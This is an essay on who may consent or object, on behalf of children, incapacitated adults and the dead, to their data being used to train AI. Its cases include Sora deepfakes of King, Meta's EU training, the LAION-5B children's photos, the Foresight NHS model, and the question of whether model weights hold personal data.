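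In mid-October OpenAI stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora 2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports that OpenAI accepted, in a joint statement with King's estate, that public figures and their families have the final say over the use of their likenesses. Other public figures' estates could also ask OpenAI to block the use of a likeness, but they had to find the videos and object before anything changed. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review piece, criticises OpenAI for shifting that burden onto families.

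The statement dealt with King's likeness in users' videos and made no promise about footage of him in training data. Blocking requests for King changes what users can make with a model but does not change its weights. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports. The closure removed the place where the families had seen the problem.

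The King family's case also shows why it matters who counts as the estate. In 2014 the company that manages King's estate sued Bernice King for his Nobel medal and travelling Bible, after her two brothers outvoted her on selling them. In 2025 she and the estate both wanted the videos stopped. If they had disagreed, OpenAI's policy would have left the decision to "authorized representatives or estate owners", meaning the shareholders of the estate's company.

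### When relatives do the talking

Families may want to use the data themselves. Another driver shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in Arizona in 2021. For the sentencing in 2025, his sister Stacey Wales and her family made an AI avatar of him from photographs and a YouTube video, and it addressed the judge. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that Wales left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would have said. The avatar did not forgive the shooter, because she didn't know whether Pelkey would have, and it did not ask for a particular sentence.

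That is careful substituted judgment, probably more careful than most proxies manage. Wales also said she personally wanted the longest sentence the court could give. The judge imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026 an Arizona appeals court overturned the sentence, holding that the trial court had made a fundamental error by allowing the video and relying on it.

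The avatar used her brother's face and voice to present Wales's guess at what he would have said. If she had told the judge herself, everyone would have known that they were listening to her. However good the guess was, nobody could cross-examine him about it. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist who discussed the case with Wales at Harvard, made the related point that nobody is completely predictable.

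Relatives can also be the people the dead person was keeping something from. Edwards and Harbinja (2013), in *Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy*, adapt a real American case about a dead marine's email. In their version, his widow gets a court order for his messages and finds that he had been having an affair with a fellow soldier and had written that his wife was never to know. In another example, a novelist makes clear that she wants no unfinished work published. After her death, her son persuades a storage company to give him a draft and sells it, although her will had left everything to an executor who knew her wishes.

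### Four proposals

Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed several ways to fill the gap. These proposals are easiest to compare when applied to Irene, who wants to sell, and Claire, who wants to delete.

Haneman (2025), in *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, would give the dead a right to have their data deleted for a limited time. She thinks existing law probably deals well enough with unauthorised commercial replicas. Her proposal covers training, which likeness laws miss, since nobody can train on deleted recordings. If the executor holds the right, as with other estate business, the person Walter named in his will would decide the dispute. Nobody profits from a deletion, so the executor has little financial reason to request one. As executor, Irene could still get her way by letting the time run out, and the company could pay her to wait. The time limit would also run during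 the months when families are grieving and least likely to write to a university about old tapes.

Bartholomew would create a property right against digital reanimation, lasting 20 years. He chose a single generation because he worries that estates with longer control over a star would keep reusing the same performances and crowd out new ones. The right would give heirs time to finish a film whose actor had died, and a financial reason to collect and preserve recordings. People could also give the right up. He would require platforms to offer a plain option for deleting everything at death, since the current model law on digital accounts lets companies decide whether to offer one and how it works.

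Bartholomew's proposed right would belong only to people who used their image commercially in life. Everyone else's image would enter the public domain at death. He counts the freedom to use dead people's faces and voices for AI training as an advantage, and compares it with medical research on cadavers. So neither Irene nor Claire would have a say. Had Walter been an actor, they would share the right as heirs, who are meant to profit from it, but Bartholomew sets no rule for disputes between them.

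Bartholomew concedes that this disappoints people who avoided publicity all their lives. He answers that privacy harms fade at death, but this depends on the argument about Epicurus. If Feinberg is right, a man who refused every advertisement has at least as much at stake as one who made fifty. The case of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered teenager, is difficult for Bartholomew's proposal. Eighteen years after her death, her father found that a user had made a chatbot on Character.AI that impersonated her. She had never sold her image. Bartholomew would leave her family to sue for emotional distress, but he also argues that such claims weaken with time.

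*Postmortem Privacy* (2024), by the legal scholars Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman, disputes the common American view that privacy ends at death. A privacy right would suit Claire better than a property right, because she could defend her father's secrets even if nobody wanted to pay for them, and it would give Irene nothing to sell. But relatives could still quarrel over whether to disclose a secret, and the marine's widow could hold the right meant to protect his secret from her.

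*Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) is the only one of the four that is mainly about training. Its first principle is deletion. A contact whom the person chose in life would confirm the death, and within about 30 days the company would delete the data, remove their influence from its models and report back. Whether a company can remove that influence is a separate question. The second principle is inheritance, which has three forms: heirs may delete the data, receive the data, or receive money made from the data without seeing them. The third principle limits what others may do with donated data, ruling out targeted advertising, political persuasion and misleading voice clones.

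If Walter had named a contact, that would settle the matter, but otherwise the principles give no way to choose between his heirs. The option of money without access is clever because it lets a son inherit the value of his mother's messages without reading them, but it also makes selling easier. An heir who has to listen to the tapes before signing may well have second thoughts, while one who is paid without hearing them has none of the information a proxy needs.

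All four proposals need a rule for families who disagree. Estonian law lets any one heir consent, while New York's follows the majority. For commercial training, there is a good case for letting any close relative block the sale, because Claire's refusal would deprive the company of one voice among many, while Irene's consent would be hard to undo. A veto suits medical research less well, since an angry brother could withhold a scan that his sister had good reason to think the patient would have given. For research, it would be better to follow whoever has evidence of what the dead person wanted, and to give no say to anyone who is being paid.

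### The Lacks family

In 1951 a doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking whether researchers could use it. She died that October, aged 31. Her cells kept dividing, unlike any the laboratory had grown before. Scientists named them HeLa and sent them around the world, and laboratories still use them.

In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the HeLa genome online. This broke no rule, because Lacks had been dead for over 60 years and anyone could obtain the cells. But her children and grandchildren were alive. A child inherits half of each parent's genome, so if Lacks carried one copy of a harmful variant, each child had a 1 in 2 chance of carrying it, each grandchild 1 in 4 and each great-grandchild 1 in 8. Anybody with the sequence could have learnt something about the health of dozens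 of people who had never given a sample. The tumour's own mutations obscure some of the inherited sequence, but much of it is still readable.

The team took the data down after the family and other scientists protested. That August the US National Institutes of Health reached an agreement with the family. Researchers now apply for access to the genome, and a panel that includes members of the Lacks family reviews their applications. They may use the data only for biomedical research and may not contact the family.

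The relatives on that panel are deciding partly for Lacks and partly for themselves. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues argue that a dead person's genetic data can be the personal data of living relatives, to which the GDPR still applies. If so, a granddaughter who objects is a data subject in her own right and doesn't need to show what her grandmother would have wanted. Her cousin's agreement doesn't waive her claim. But she and her cousin share some of the genome, so nobody can delete her quarter and leave his intact. A review panel with relatives on it is a reasonable compromise, though two or three people can hardly represent every descendant.

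The estate later sought money by suing Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells products made with HeLa cells. The two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms.

Genomes are the clearest example, but other records also describe more than one person. Walter's recordings include remarks about his daughter, and a family's old letters mention an aunt's breakdown. When one of the writers dies, the others still have their own claims.

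### Legacy contacts and what people want

Some technology companies let customers decide what happens to their data when they die. Google's users can choose someone to receive their data after a period of inactivity, or have Google delete the account. Apple's users can name a legacy contact, who can access their photographs, messages and notes with a key and a death certificate. A legacy contact on Facebook can look after the memorial page but can't read private messages. Most American states have adopted a model law that requires companies to follow choices made through these tools.

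The tools hand over or erase an account, but they give the contact no say in whether the company trains on its contents. Van Kempen and colleagues also found that the major AI services they examined offered controls for living users but had no arrangements for when a user dies, though some people tell a chatbot things they would never put on Facebook.

Few people use the existing options for controlling their data after death. In a survey of 478 Israeli internet users, Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack found a "posthumous privacy paradox", in which people who wanted privacy after death had mostly done nothing to secure it. A blank form is therefore poor evidence of indifference, and is as ambiguous as an unanswered letter from a biobank to a participant who has turned 18.

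Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar, asked Americans in 2023 about a family that digitally recreates a young woman who has died. About 58 per cent found it acceptable if she had agreed to it, and 3 per cent if she had not. About 59 per cent did not want to be recreated themselves. People seem to care much more about what the dead person said than about what the family wants, which is closer to Feinberg's view than to the survivors' view. Opposition to training might be milder, because training is less vivid than the access and replicas these surveys asked about.

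### Giving data away

Some people would like researchers to have their data after they die. Jenny Krutzinna, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, working at Oxford with funding from Microsoft, designed a scheme called posthumous medical data donation. It works like an organ donor register, but donors answer more questions. They learn what kind of research would use their records, who might profit and who controls access. They can exclude parts of the record, such as psychiatric notes, and can change their minds until they die. The scheme encourages them to talk to relatives first, especially close genetic ones.

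People who agree before they die to donate their data give their own consent, which removes most of the need for a proxy. This kind of consent also suits AI better than most consent to the use of data during life, because a donor could permit diagnostic models and rule out anything that imitates a voice.

De Miguel Beriain and colleagues think donation is the wrong default, because several of its supporters' reasons, such as the unfairness of receiving health care and giving nothing back, would equally support taking the data without asking. The American commission of 1977 made the same complaint about McCormick's argument. They propose letting researchers use dead people's health data unless the person objected. The GDPR would protect relatives wherever the data also describe them.

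Organ donation is an imperfect guide to which default is better. A surgeon has hours to transplant a kidney and can give it to only one patient, whereas records last for decades and any number of people can copy them. The decision about records is therefore less urgent, and more can go wrong. For supervised hospital research, the opt-out is still reasonable, since most people approve of such research and few will fill in a form. For a company building a general voice model, silence should count as a refusal, because there is no comparable evidence that people would agree.

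People must also have had a chance to use an opt-out. Walter could have objected to the speech study while he was well, if anyone had told him what the study might become. A patient who died in 1985 had no opt-out register to sign, and hospitals hold many records of patients like her.

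## Uses of data for which nobody's consent is sought

Most of the people whose data have trained AI models were not asked for consent, and the law often didn't require it. A company in Europe can claim a legitimate interest in training. Much American privacy law doesn't cover information that is already public. Hospitals can remove the names from their records and use what remains, and health authorities can give researchers access to records without writing to the patients. In all these cases a proxy's consent isn't needed, though the proxy may still be able to object, opt out or complain.

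### Legitimate interests

The GDPR lists consent as only one of six legal bases for using personal data, though journalists often write that European law requires it for any use, as Cole (2026) does in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*. Companies that train on large collections of data usually rely on another basis, legitimate interests, to which the EU's Court of Justice applies a three-part test. The company must pursue a real and lawful interest, which can be commercial. It must need the data, meaning no less intrusive method would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned, especially children, must not outweigh the company's. The company applies this test itself first, and a regulator or court may check the result later.

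In return, people can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. A parent can generally object for a young child, and Daniel could object for Ruth if he has legal authority over her data. Either could also complain to a regulator. But the company decides before anyone objects, so the right is only useful to people who hear about the plan in time.

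### Meta's training on European posts

In June 2024 Meta told its European users that it would start training AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts later that month. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta announced a revised plan in April 2025 and began training on 27 May. Meta uses adults' public posts, photographs and comments, as well as their conversations with its AI features. It leaves out minors' accounts, and adults can object through an online form.

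Children's data gets into Meta's training data anyway. Some children have adult accounts because they gave a false age, and Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, argues that Meta has no effective way to protect them. Many more appear in pictures that parents, grandparents, schools and sports clubs post.

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta before it began training AI on public posts. The court acknowledged that adults and institutions post photographs of children, that someone who appears on another person's account is protected only if the account holder acts, and that schools, nurseries and other institutions couldn't object for their accounts at all. It still decided for Meta, partly because the posts were already public, Meta removed some identifying details, and information that occurs only once in a huge collection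 is unlikely to come out of the model unchanged. That last reason is fair for a toddler in one birthday photograph but much weaker for a vlogger's daughter with hundreds of hours of video under her own name.

The court's treatment of sensitive data matters most for proxies. The GDPR normally forbids the use of health data and certain other kinds of data, unless the person concerned has manifestly made them public. The judges held that this exception is a waiver, which people can make only for themselves. On that reasoning, a mother who posts about her son's epilepsy hasn't waived his protection, whereas India's law seems to treat her post as if it were his. But the judges then held that, for training of this kind, the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. Most people who depend on proxies can't make that request themselves. A parent presumably can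 make it for her child, if she knows that the post exists and that Meta is training on it. Pesch objects that the GDPR doesn't allow companies to use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interests at all, and her reading fits the text better.

Pesch also found that Meta had no procedure for people to object to the use of their data in other people's posts, and that Meta said it might still use such data after someone had objected. If the boy's grandmother shares his clip on her public Facebook page, his mother's objection doesn't cover it. But Pesch credits Meta with giving users more say than its rivals did, since people on X mostly learnt from a viral post that X was training on their tweets.

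Neither German ruling settles whether Meta's AI training is lawful. The Cologne court ruled in emergency proceedings, where judges make only a quick review. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig dismissed a second application, from the Dutch consumer foundation SOMI, because it considered the matter no longer urgent. SOMI still maintained afterwards that Meta had broken the GDPR, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025).

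In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could train on the content of websites connected to them. After protests it dropped the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products, though Cole thinks the new wording is still very broad. A dance school with a business account may well have pupils' photographs on its website, and their parents will never see the terms. Some European users posted Instagram walkthroughs of their successful objections. The form asks for a reason, and when Cole tried it from the United States through a connection that made her appear to be in London, her attempt was rejected.

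### A proposed change to European law

EU governments want to write AI training on the basis of legitimate interests into the GDPR. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state expressly that companies may use personal data on this basis to develop and run AI. Many companies already do so, and the change would remove most of the doubt about whether they may.

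The Commission's draft kept the balancing test, with its special mention of children, and added an unconditional right to object. A parent would no longer need to give a reason for objecting, which is an improvement, but she would still have to find out about the training first. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's version "digital expropriation". The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the three institutions must then agree on a text, so the GDPR stays as it is for now.

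### Photographs that were already public

American privacy laws often exempt publicly available information. California's exemption covers what a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public. It also covers information that a person disclosed to someone who then passed it on, unless the person had restricted it to a particular audience, which a toddler won't do. Even Senator Markey's bill to ban training on minors' chatbot data exempts public information. Under such exemptions, a parent can only take down her own posts, which doesn't affect copies that a company already holds.

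The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions, which developers used to train image generators. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children in it, and the group's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children. The photographs showed births, birthday parties and school events. One caption gave the full names of two boys, aged three and four, and the name of their preschool in Perth, though nothing else about the boys seemed to be online.

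For each country the group had checked fewer than 5,850 entries, which is less than one in a million. The reports don't describe a random sample, so nobody can scale the totals up, but the true totals are almost certainly much higher.

The pictures were "public" in the sense that a crawler could reach them. Families had posted some on personal blogs that few people read, and schools and hired photographers had uploaded others. One image came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of searches. LAION replied that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it called the most effective protection. Removal would help against future crawls if parents knew about the pictures. But parents can't delete a page from a school's website, and some families had posted their pictures a decade before the collection existed.

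LAION had already withdrawn the list in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) states that Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links, that only some of them led to private information about children, and that it removed every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal and counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION counted links while Human Rights Watch counted children, and one photograph can show several children, but this may not explain the whole difference between 399 and 720.

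Removing a link from LAION's list leaves the photograph on its website. Anyone who downloaded the old list still has the link unless they switch to the new list, as LAION advises. Removing links also did not change the models that developers had already trained.

Human Rights Watch acted here as an unappointed proxy for children whose parents mostly didn't know there was anything to complain about. It could do so only because LAION publishes its list. Companies that build their collections privately don't have to show them to anyone.

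The same collection raises a problem about the dead, because many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of dead people during mourning, as Human Rights Watch points out. A family can ask a newspaper to respect this. To ask the makers of image generators, it would first have to know which generators had trained on the picture, and by then the makers couldn't do much about it.

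### Records without names

American hospitals can take health records outside HIPAA by de-identifying them. One way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, small-area addresses and full-face photographs. The other is to have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The hospital may then train a model on the records or sell them to someone who will. HIPAA gives the patient no right to refuse, so a parent or executor has none either. Removing the names also makes a later objection impractical, because nobody can easily find the patient's record to take it out.

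Under the GDPR, records remain personal data if someone holds a key that links them back to patients, and patients keep the right to object. Only truly anonymous data fall outside the law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus keeps the existing definition of personal data. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI model's weights can be personal data.

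De-identification protects patients with common conditions better than those with rare ones. A record of a broken wrist could belong to thousands of children, while a two-year-old with a metabolic disorder that affects one baby in a million may be the only such child in the state. Her parents or neighbours might recognise her record. De-identification also doesn't address objections to how the data is used. A mother may not mind the risk of a leak but object to a drug company profiting from her daughter's illness.

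### Foresight

Foresight, a model developed in England, is one of the largest examples of training on health records without consent. Given a patient's medical history as a sequence of events, it predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) data from about 57 million people, roughly everybody in England, including newborn babies, people with advanced dementia, and some patients who will have died since their doctors made the records. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reports that the pilot was limited to research on Covid-19 and ran inside a secure NHS computing environment. The researchers hoped the model would help doctors intervene earlier.

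NHS England paused the Foresight AI project soon after it was announced in May 2025. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* explains that a joint committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association had questioned whether training the model on patient records was lawful. Family doctors had supplied the records for Covid-19 research, and the committee doubted that this covered building such a model. In July 2026 NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused.

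The doctors were defending the terms on which they had released their patients' records. Relatives don't have that power, and in this case it was more effective than anything a parent could have done. A mother could not have objected to Foresight before hearing of it, and the researchers had already begun training it by the time the newspapers reported it.

### England's opt-out

Patients in England can register a national opt-out, which stops the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning. Parents can opt out for a child under 13, and from 13 the child decides. Researchers usually don't accept a child's own permission until a much later age. The lower age for opting out is right, because refusing takes less understanding than giving permission. A choice stands until somebody changes it, so a parent's opt-out presumably continues after the child turns 13 unless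 the child reverses it.

In England, an attorney, a court-appointed deputy or someone else with formal authority can opt an adult without capacity out of the use of their records. A daughter who has looked after her father for years without formal authority can't do this for him. This is oddly strict, since under the Mental Capacity Act she could keep him out of a research project just by advising that he would have declined.

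An opt-out that someone registered while alive continues after death, but relatives can't register one for a person who has already died. This fits the view that the dead person's own wishes are what matter, but the rule doesn't help people who died before the scheme began in 2018.

The opt-out also doesn't apply to anonymised data, to uses that the law requires, or to some public health work such as controlling an epidemic, so it probably wouldn't have kept anyone out of Foresight. A separate opt-out, which patients register with their family doctor, stops identifiable records from leaving the practice for anything except care. It could have kept people out, though few parents are likely to know that there are two opt-outs.

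### The cost of leaving people out

The usual defence of training models on patient data without consent is that it would be impossible to ask everyone. Researchers tried to contact participants in lung cancer research about sharing their data. If NHS England had written to all 57 million patients and they had replied at the same rate, nearly 30 million would not have replied. People in care homes and children in foster care would probably be among the hardest to reach. A strict consent rule would then exclude many of the people who most need a proxy, and doctors would have a model trained on little data about them.

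Losing data has a measurable cost. Suppose a hospital has recordings from 400 babies with a rare form of epilepsy and wants to know how often a model recognises it. If the model is right for 80 per cent of them, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

so the true rate probably lies between 76 and 84 per cent. Now suppose that the hospital asks the families first and only 21 per cent agree, as happened when the proton radiotherapy registry wrote to its former child patients. With 84 babies the standard error is 0.044, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 89 per cent. A hospital might reasonably use a model that catches 84 per cent of cases and reject one that catches 71. If the families who didn't answer differ from those who did, the estimate may also be wrong in a way that its standard error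 doesn't reveal.

There is good evidence that models can work much worse for some groups than for others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The companies hadn't published their training data, so the test couldn't prove the cause, but the most likely explanation is that the data included too few pictures of darker-skinned women.

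The argument that exclusion from the data harms a group works well for Foresight and badly for LAION-5B. A child with epilepsy gains if models are more accurate about children with epilepsy, but children don't gain in the same way when an image generator gets better at drawing children. Human Rights Watch reports that people have used such generators to make sexual images of real children from innocent photographs, and that pictures of Australian children help a model produce realistic images of Australian children. A group can be better off without good representation in a model, so anyone who appeals to the harm of exclusion should have to say what the model will do for the people it includes.

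### Who can still refuse

The objection to these routes is that they protect people according to how well they can look after themselves. An adult who dislikes Meta's plan can fill in a form in a few minutes. A baby on a nursery's Facebook page depends on somebody noticing. The proxies' powers vary a good deal:

| Route | Parent of a young child | Relative of an adult without capacity | Relative of a dead person |
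|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests (EU) | Can object and complain | Can do the same with legal authority | Nothing under the GDPR, though some national laws help |
| Public information (United States) | Can take down her own posts | Can take down his own posts | Can take down his own posts |
| De-identified health records (United States) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Health records (England) | Can opt out until the child is 13 | Can opt out with formal authority | Nothing, though the dead person's own opt-out stands |

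​

Companies also have a reason to prefer these routes when consent is hard to get. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interviews in which people who work in the industry said they often turned to other legal bases for data they had already collected, because they could no longer get consent. So a company may need to do less when it can't ask the person than when it can, which is backwards, at least for commercial products. A company that would need a parent's consent to take a recording from a nine-year-old on its own app shouldn't be freer to use a recording of the same child that it found on her aunt's page.

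The two arguments can both be right, because they apply to different uses. It is defensible to do supervised health research without consent if the research will probably help the group concerned and there is an opt-out that works. Developers of a general commercial model cannot ask a baby or a woman with late dementia for consent, which is a reason to leave their data out, and the model will hardly be worse without it.

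### Asking an assembly

Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly" to give permission when nobody can ask each person. They model it on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland convened on abortion and same-sex marriage. The organisers would choose members at random, so that the group resembled the wider population in characteristics such as age, income and education. The members would hear from the company and its critics, discuss the proposal at length, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. The paper works through two uses, one of which is training generative AI. The proposal is a design exercise, and nobody has yet run such an assembly for a real training set.

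They argue that one person's data often reveal something about others, so the harm falls on groups and groups should decide. They add that the usual consent notices are written as if everyone who sees them can decide, though some are children and others have an intellectual disability. An assembly would relieve these people and their families of the decision. Its members would have days to learn what training involves, while a parent who gets a notice on her phone may give it ten seconds.

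An assembly's decision can't replace the boy's consent. The claim over his clip is his, and strangers chosen by lot have no more standing to waive it than the company has. Their decision is closer to a law or an ethics committee's approval, so it would be more honest to call it authorisation. That may be enough for the very small contributions that the theologian McCormick thought a community could ask even of infants. An assembly would be a better judge than a theologian or a company of which contributions are small enough.

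Random selection causes another difficulty, because babies and people with late-stage dementia could not take part even if they were chosen. The organisers would have to add people with close experience of their situations, such as parents, carers, people in the early stages of dementia, and young adults whose parents put their childhoods online. The young adults would be especially useful because they have lived with someone else's decisions about their data.

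It also has to be clear which population an assembly represents. LAION-5B links to pictures from all over the world, so a company could hold its assembly wherever people were most likely to agree. Foresight would have suited an assembly much better because it involved one health service, one population and a stated public purpose. An assembly could have allowed the training for Covid-19 research, asked for a separate decision before any wider use, and insisted that individual opt-outs apply even to de-identified records. NHS England could then have cited the assembly's decision when family doctors asked who had agreed to the training.

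## What withdrawing consent reaches

People who were never asked for consent have none to withdraw, so the families whose photos are in LAION's list of links could only object or complain. A parent who did consent can change her mind, and her child can do the same later, but how much that undoes depends on where the data have gone by then.

In this invented case, Lena, a four-year-old German girl, talks to a story app in 2026. The company that runs the app asks her mother whether it may train a speech model on the recordings, and her mother agrees. In 2027 the company releases the model's weights for anyone to download. In 2038 Lena turns 16, the age at which Germans can consent to online services for themselves, and writes to the company to withdraw her mother's consent.

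### Following the recordings

The original files are the easiest to delete. The company finds Lena's account and deletes her recordings, and its staff can check that they are gone. Backups take longer because companies usually overwrite them on a schedule. A deleted file can survive in a backup for months, and restoring an old backup brings the file back unless somebody repeats the deletion. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) reports that European regulators who looked at erasure requests in 2025 found recurring problems with backups and inconsistent deletion. Lena couldn't detect either problem from outside the company.

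Suppose the company also lent the recordings to a university and a labelling contractor. If it erases them, the GDPR obliges it to tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, recommends keeping a log of downloads and using the dataset's licence to require recipients to pass on erasures. This works for recipients who signed an agreement. But if one of the contractor's employees kept a private copy, neither the company nor Lena knows whom to contact.

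The company will also have made new datasets from the audio, such as transcripts, labels and tables of pitch measurements. These can remain after the recordings are deleted, and if engineers have removed the account numbers, it may be impossible to find Lena's rows. The CNIL doesn't require an organisation to keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them so and they agreed on that basis. Lena's mother may therefore have kept the right to withdraw but given up the practical means of doing so. Lena can offer extra information to help the company find her data, such as a recording, but her voice at 16 won't match her voice at four, so she would need an old clip, such as one from a family phone.

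While a model is training, engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights, called checkpoints. If a refusal arrives soon after the software first used Lena's recordings, they can go back to a checkpoint saved before then and continue without her data. They rarely have long to do this, because the software normally takes the data in random order. If Lena has m recordings, the first appears on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through the data, or after 1 per cent of the first pass if she has 99. Refusing before training starts is much simpler. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* suggests that, for particularly sensitive data, organisations should leave a reasonable time between telling people and training.

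Once the company runs the finished model as a service, it can switch the model off, train a new one without Lena's data, or leave the weights unchanged and filter the outputs. Other methods aim to remove her contribution with less computation than retraining, but they vary in how well they work. Outsiders see only the outputs, so she has to rely on the company to tell her which of these it has done.

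A company that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and urge people to switch to a newer version, but it can't delete files on other people's computers and mostly doesn't know who has them. Some of those people will have trained their copies further and published the results. CNIL's *Open source AI project* explains that if a model was trained on personal data, models built from it are likely to contain those data too, and so are models built from those. The regulator has built a tool that traces the ancestors and descendants of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and released a faster version in August 2026. A company that downloaded the weights and uses them privately wouldn't appear in the tool.

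Other developers may also train on what the model produces. Someone could use the model trained on Lena's recordings to generate a million sentences of artificial children's speech, then build a new model from those. Her recordings would not be in the new training set, and the new model's makers may not know that the story app existed. Her influence on the new model is probably tiny, unless the first model reproduced something of hers outright, but nobody could tell her how large it is.

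### What withdrawal changes in law

Under the GDPR, Lena's withdrawal stops the company from relying on her mother's consent in future, but the training in 2027 remains lawful. Erasure is a separate right, and Lena has two grounds for it. One applies when a person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis. The other covers data that online services collected from children. According to the regulation's preamble, erasure matters particularly for people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and they can still ask for it as adults. Lena didn't consent herself, which if anything strengthens her case.

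The company might reply that it now relies on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in its 2020 guidelines on consent, says a company can't silently switch from consent to another legal basis. A university would have a stronger argument for keeping the data, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where deletion would seriously impair scientific research.

In the United States, 2010 guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services lets researchers keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew, even if it identifies the person, as long as the analysis falls within the study that the review board approved. In trials of drugs and medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration requires them to keep it, because patients who drop out are often the ones who had side effects. Researchers in other studies may agree to delete the data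 but don't have to. Oddly, a child who has grown up is in a stronger position than an adult who changes his mind, because researchers normally have to ask the grown child again, while the adult's old consent still covers the data already collected.

Until Lena is old enough to decide, whoever has parental responsibility can withdraw consent for her. After that, she can withdraw it herself, even though someone else gave it. A proxy with legal authority over the data of an adult who has lost capacity can also withdraw consent, but if the adult gave that consent himself, the proxy needs some reason to think he would have changed his mind. Heirs have only the rights that national laws give them.

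### Whether weights are personal data

Lena's right to erasure applies to personal data. If the model's weights contain hers, she can ask the company to do something about the model. Otherwise, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and her request covers only the files.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, argued that a language model stores no personal data. Training software cuts text into fragments called tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record which fragments tend to follow which others. According to the paper, none of this relates to a particular person in the way that an internet address or an exam script does. It acknowledged that researchers had made some models reproduce training text, but argued that such attacks took too much expertise and effort to count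 in law, and might be illegal. The paper concluded that people could make requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not about the model, and that a business could lawfully use a model whose developer had trained it unlawfully.

The point about fragments isn't enough, because the letters of the alphabet don't relate to anybody either, but a medical report made of them does. The paper also contrasted weights with encryption, which a key can reverse exactly. But a compressed photograph still shows whose face it is, even though the original can't be restored exactly. The test should be whether somebody can get the information out.

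The EDPB took roughly that position five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so regulators have to examine each model. They should treat a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data from the weights or that queries could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They may demand stronger tests for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's staff can access.

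Because the test covers every person, a model that has memorised one child's recordings contains that child's personal data, however little it retains about the other million. The opinion also says that a model tuned to imitate a person's voice can never be anonymous. So if the company sold a talking doll with Lena's voice, her right would clearly apply to the model. If the model only turns speech into text, the company would have a reasonable chance of showing that it doesn't contain her personal data. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* tells developers who train on personal data to carry out this analysis every time. If they decide that the GDPR doesn't apply, they must be able to show a regulator why.

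Hamburg's commissioner gave up his earlier view in May 2025, at the Cologne court's hearing on Meta's training, according to CR-online.

Courts have since had to decide in copyright cases whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court reasoned that a song doesn't need to be stored as a separate file, and that it is enough if the weights hold it in a form that technical means can make perceptible. The judges inferred that Suno's weights held the songs because its outputs matched them too closely for chance. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment isn't final. An English court had found, however, that the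 weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion don't store protected works, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*.

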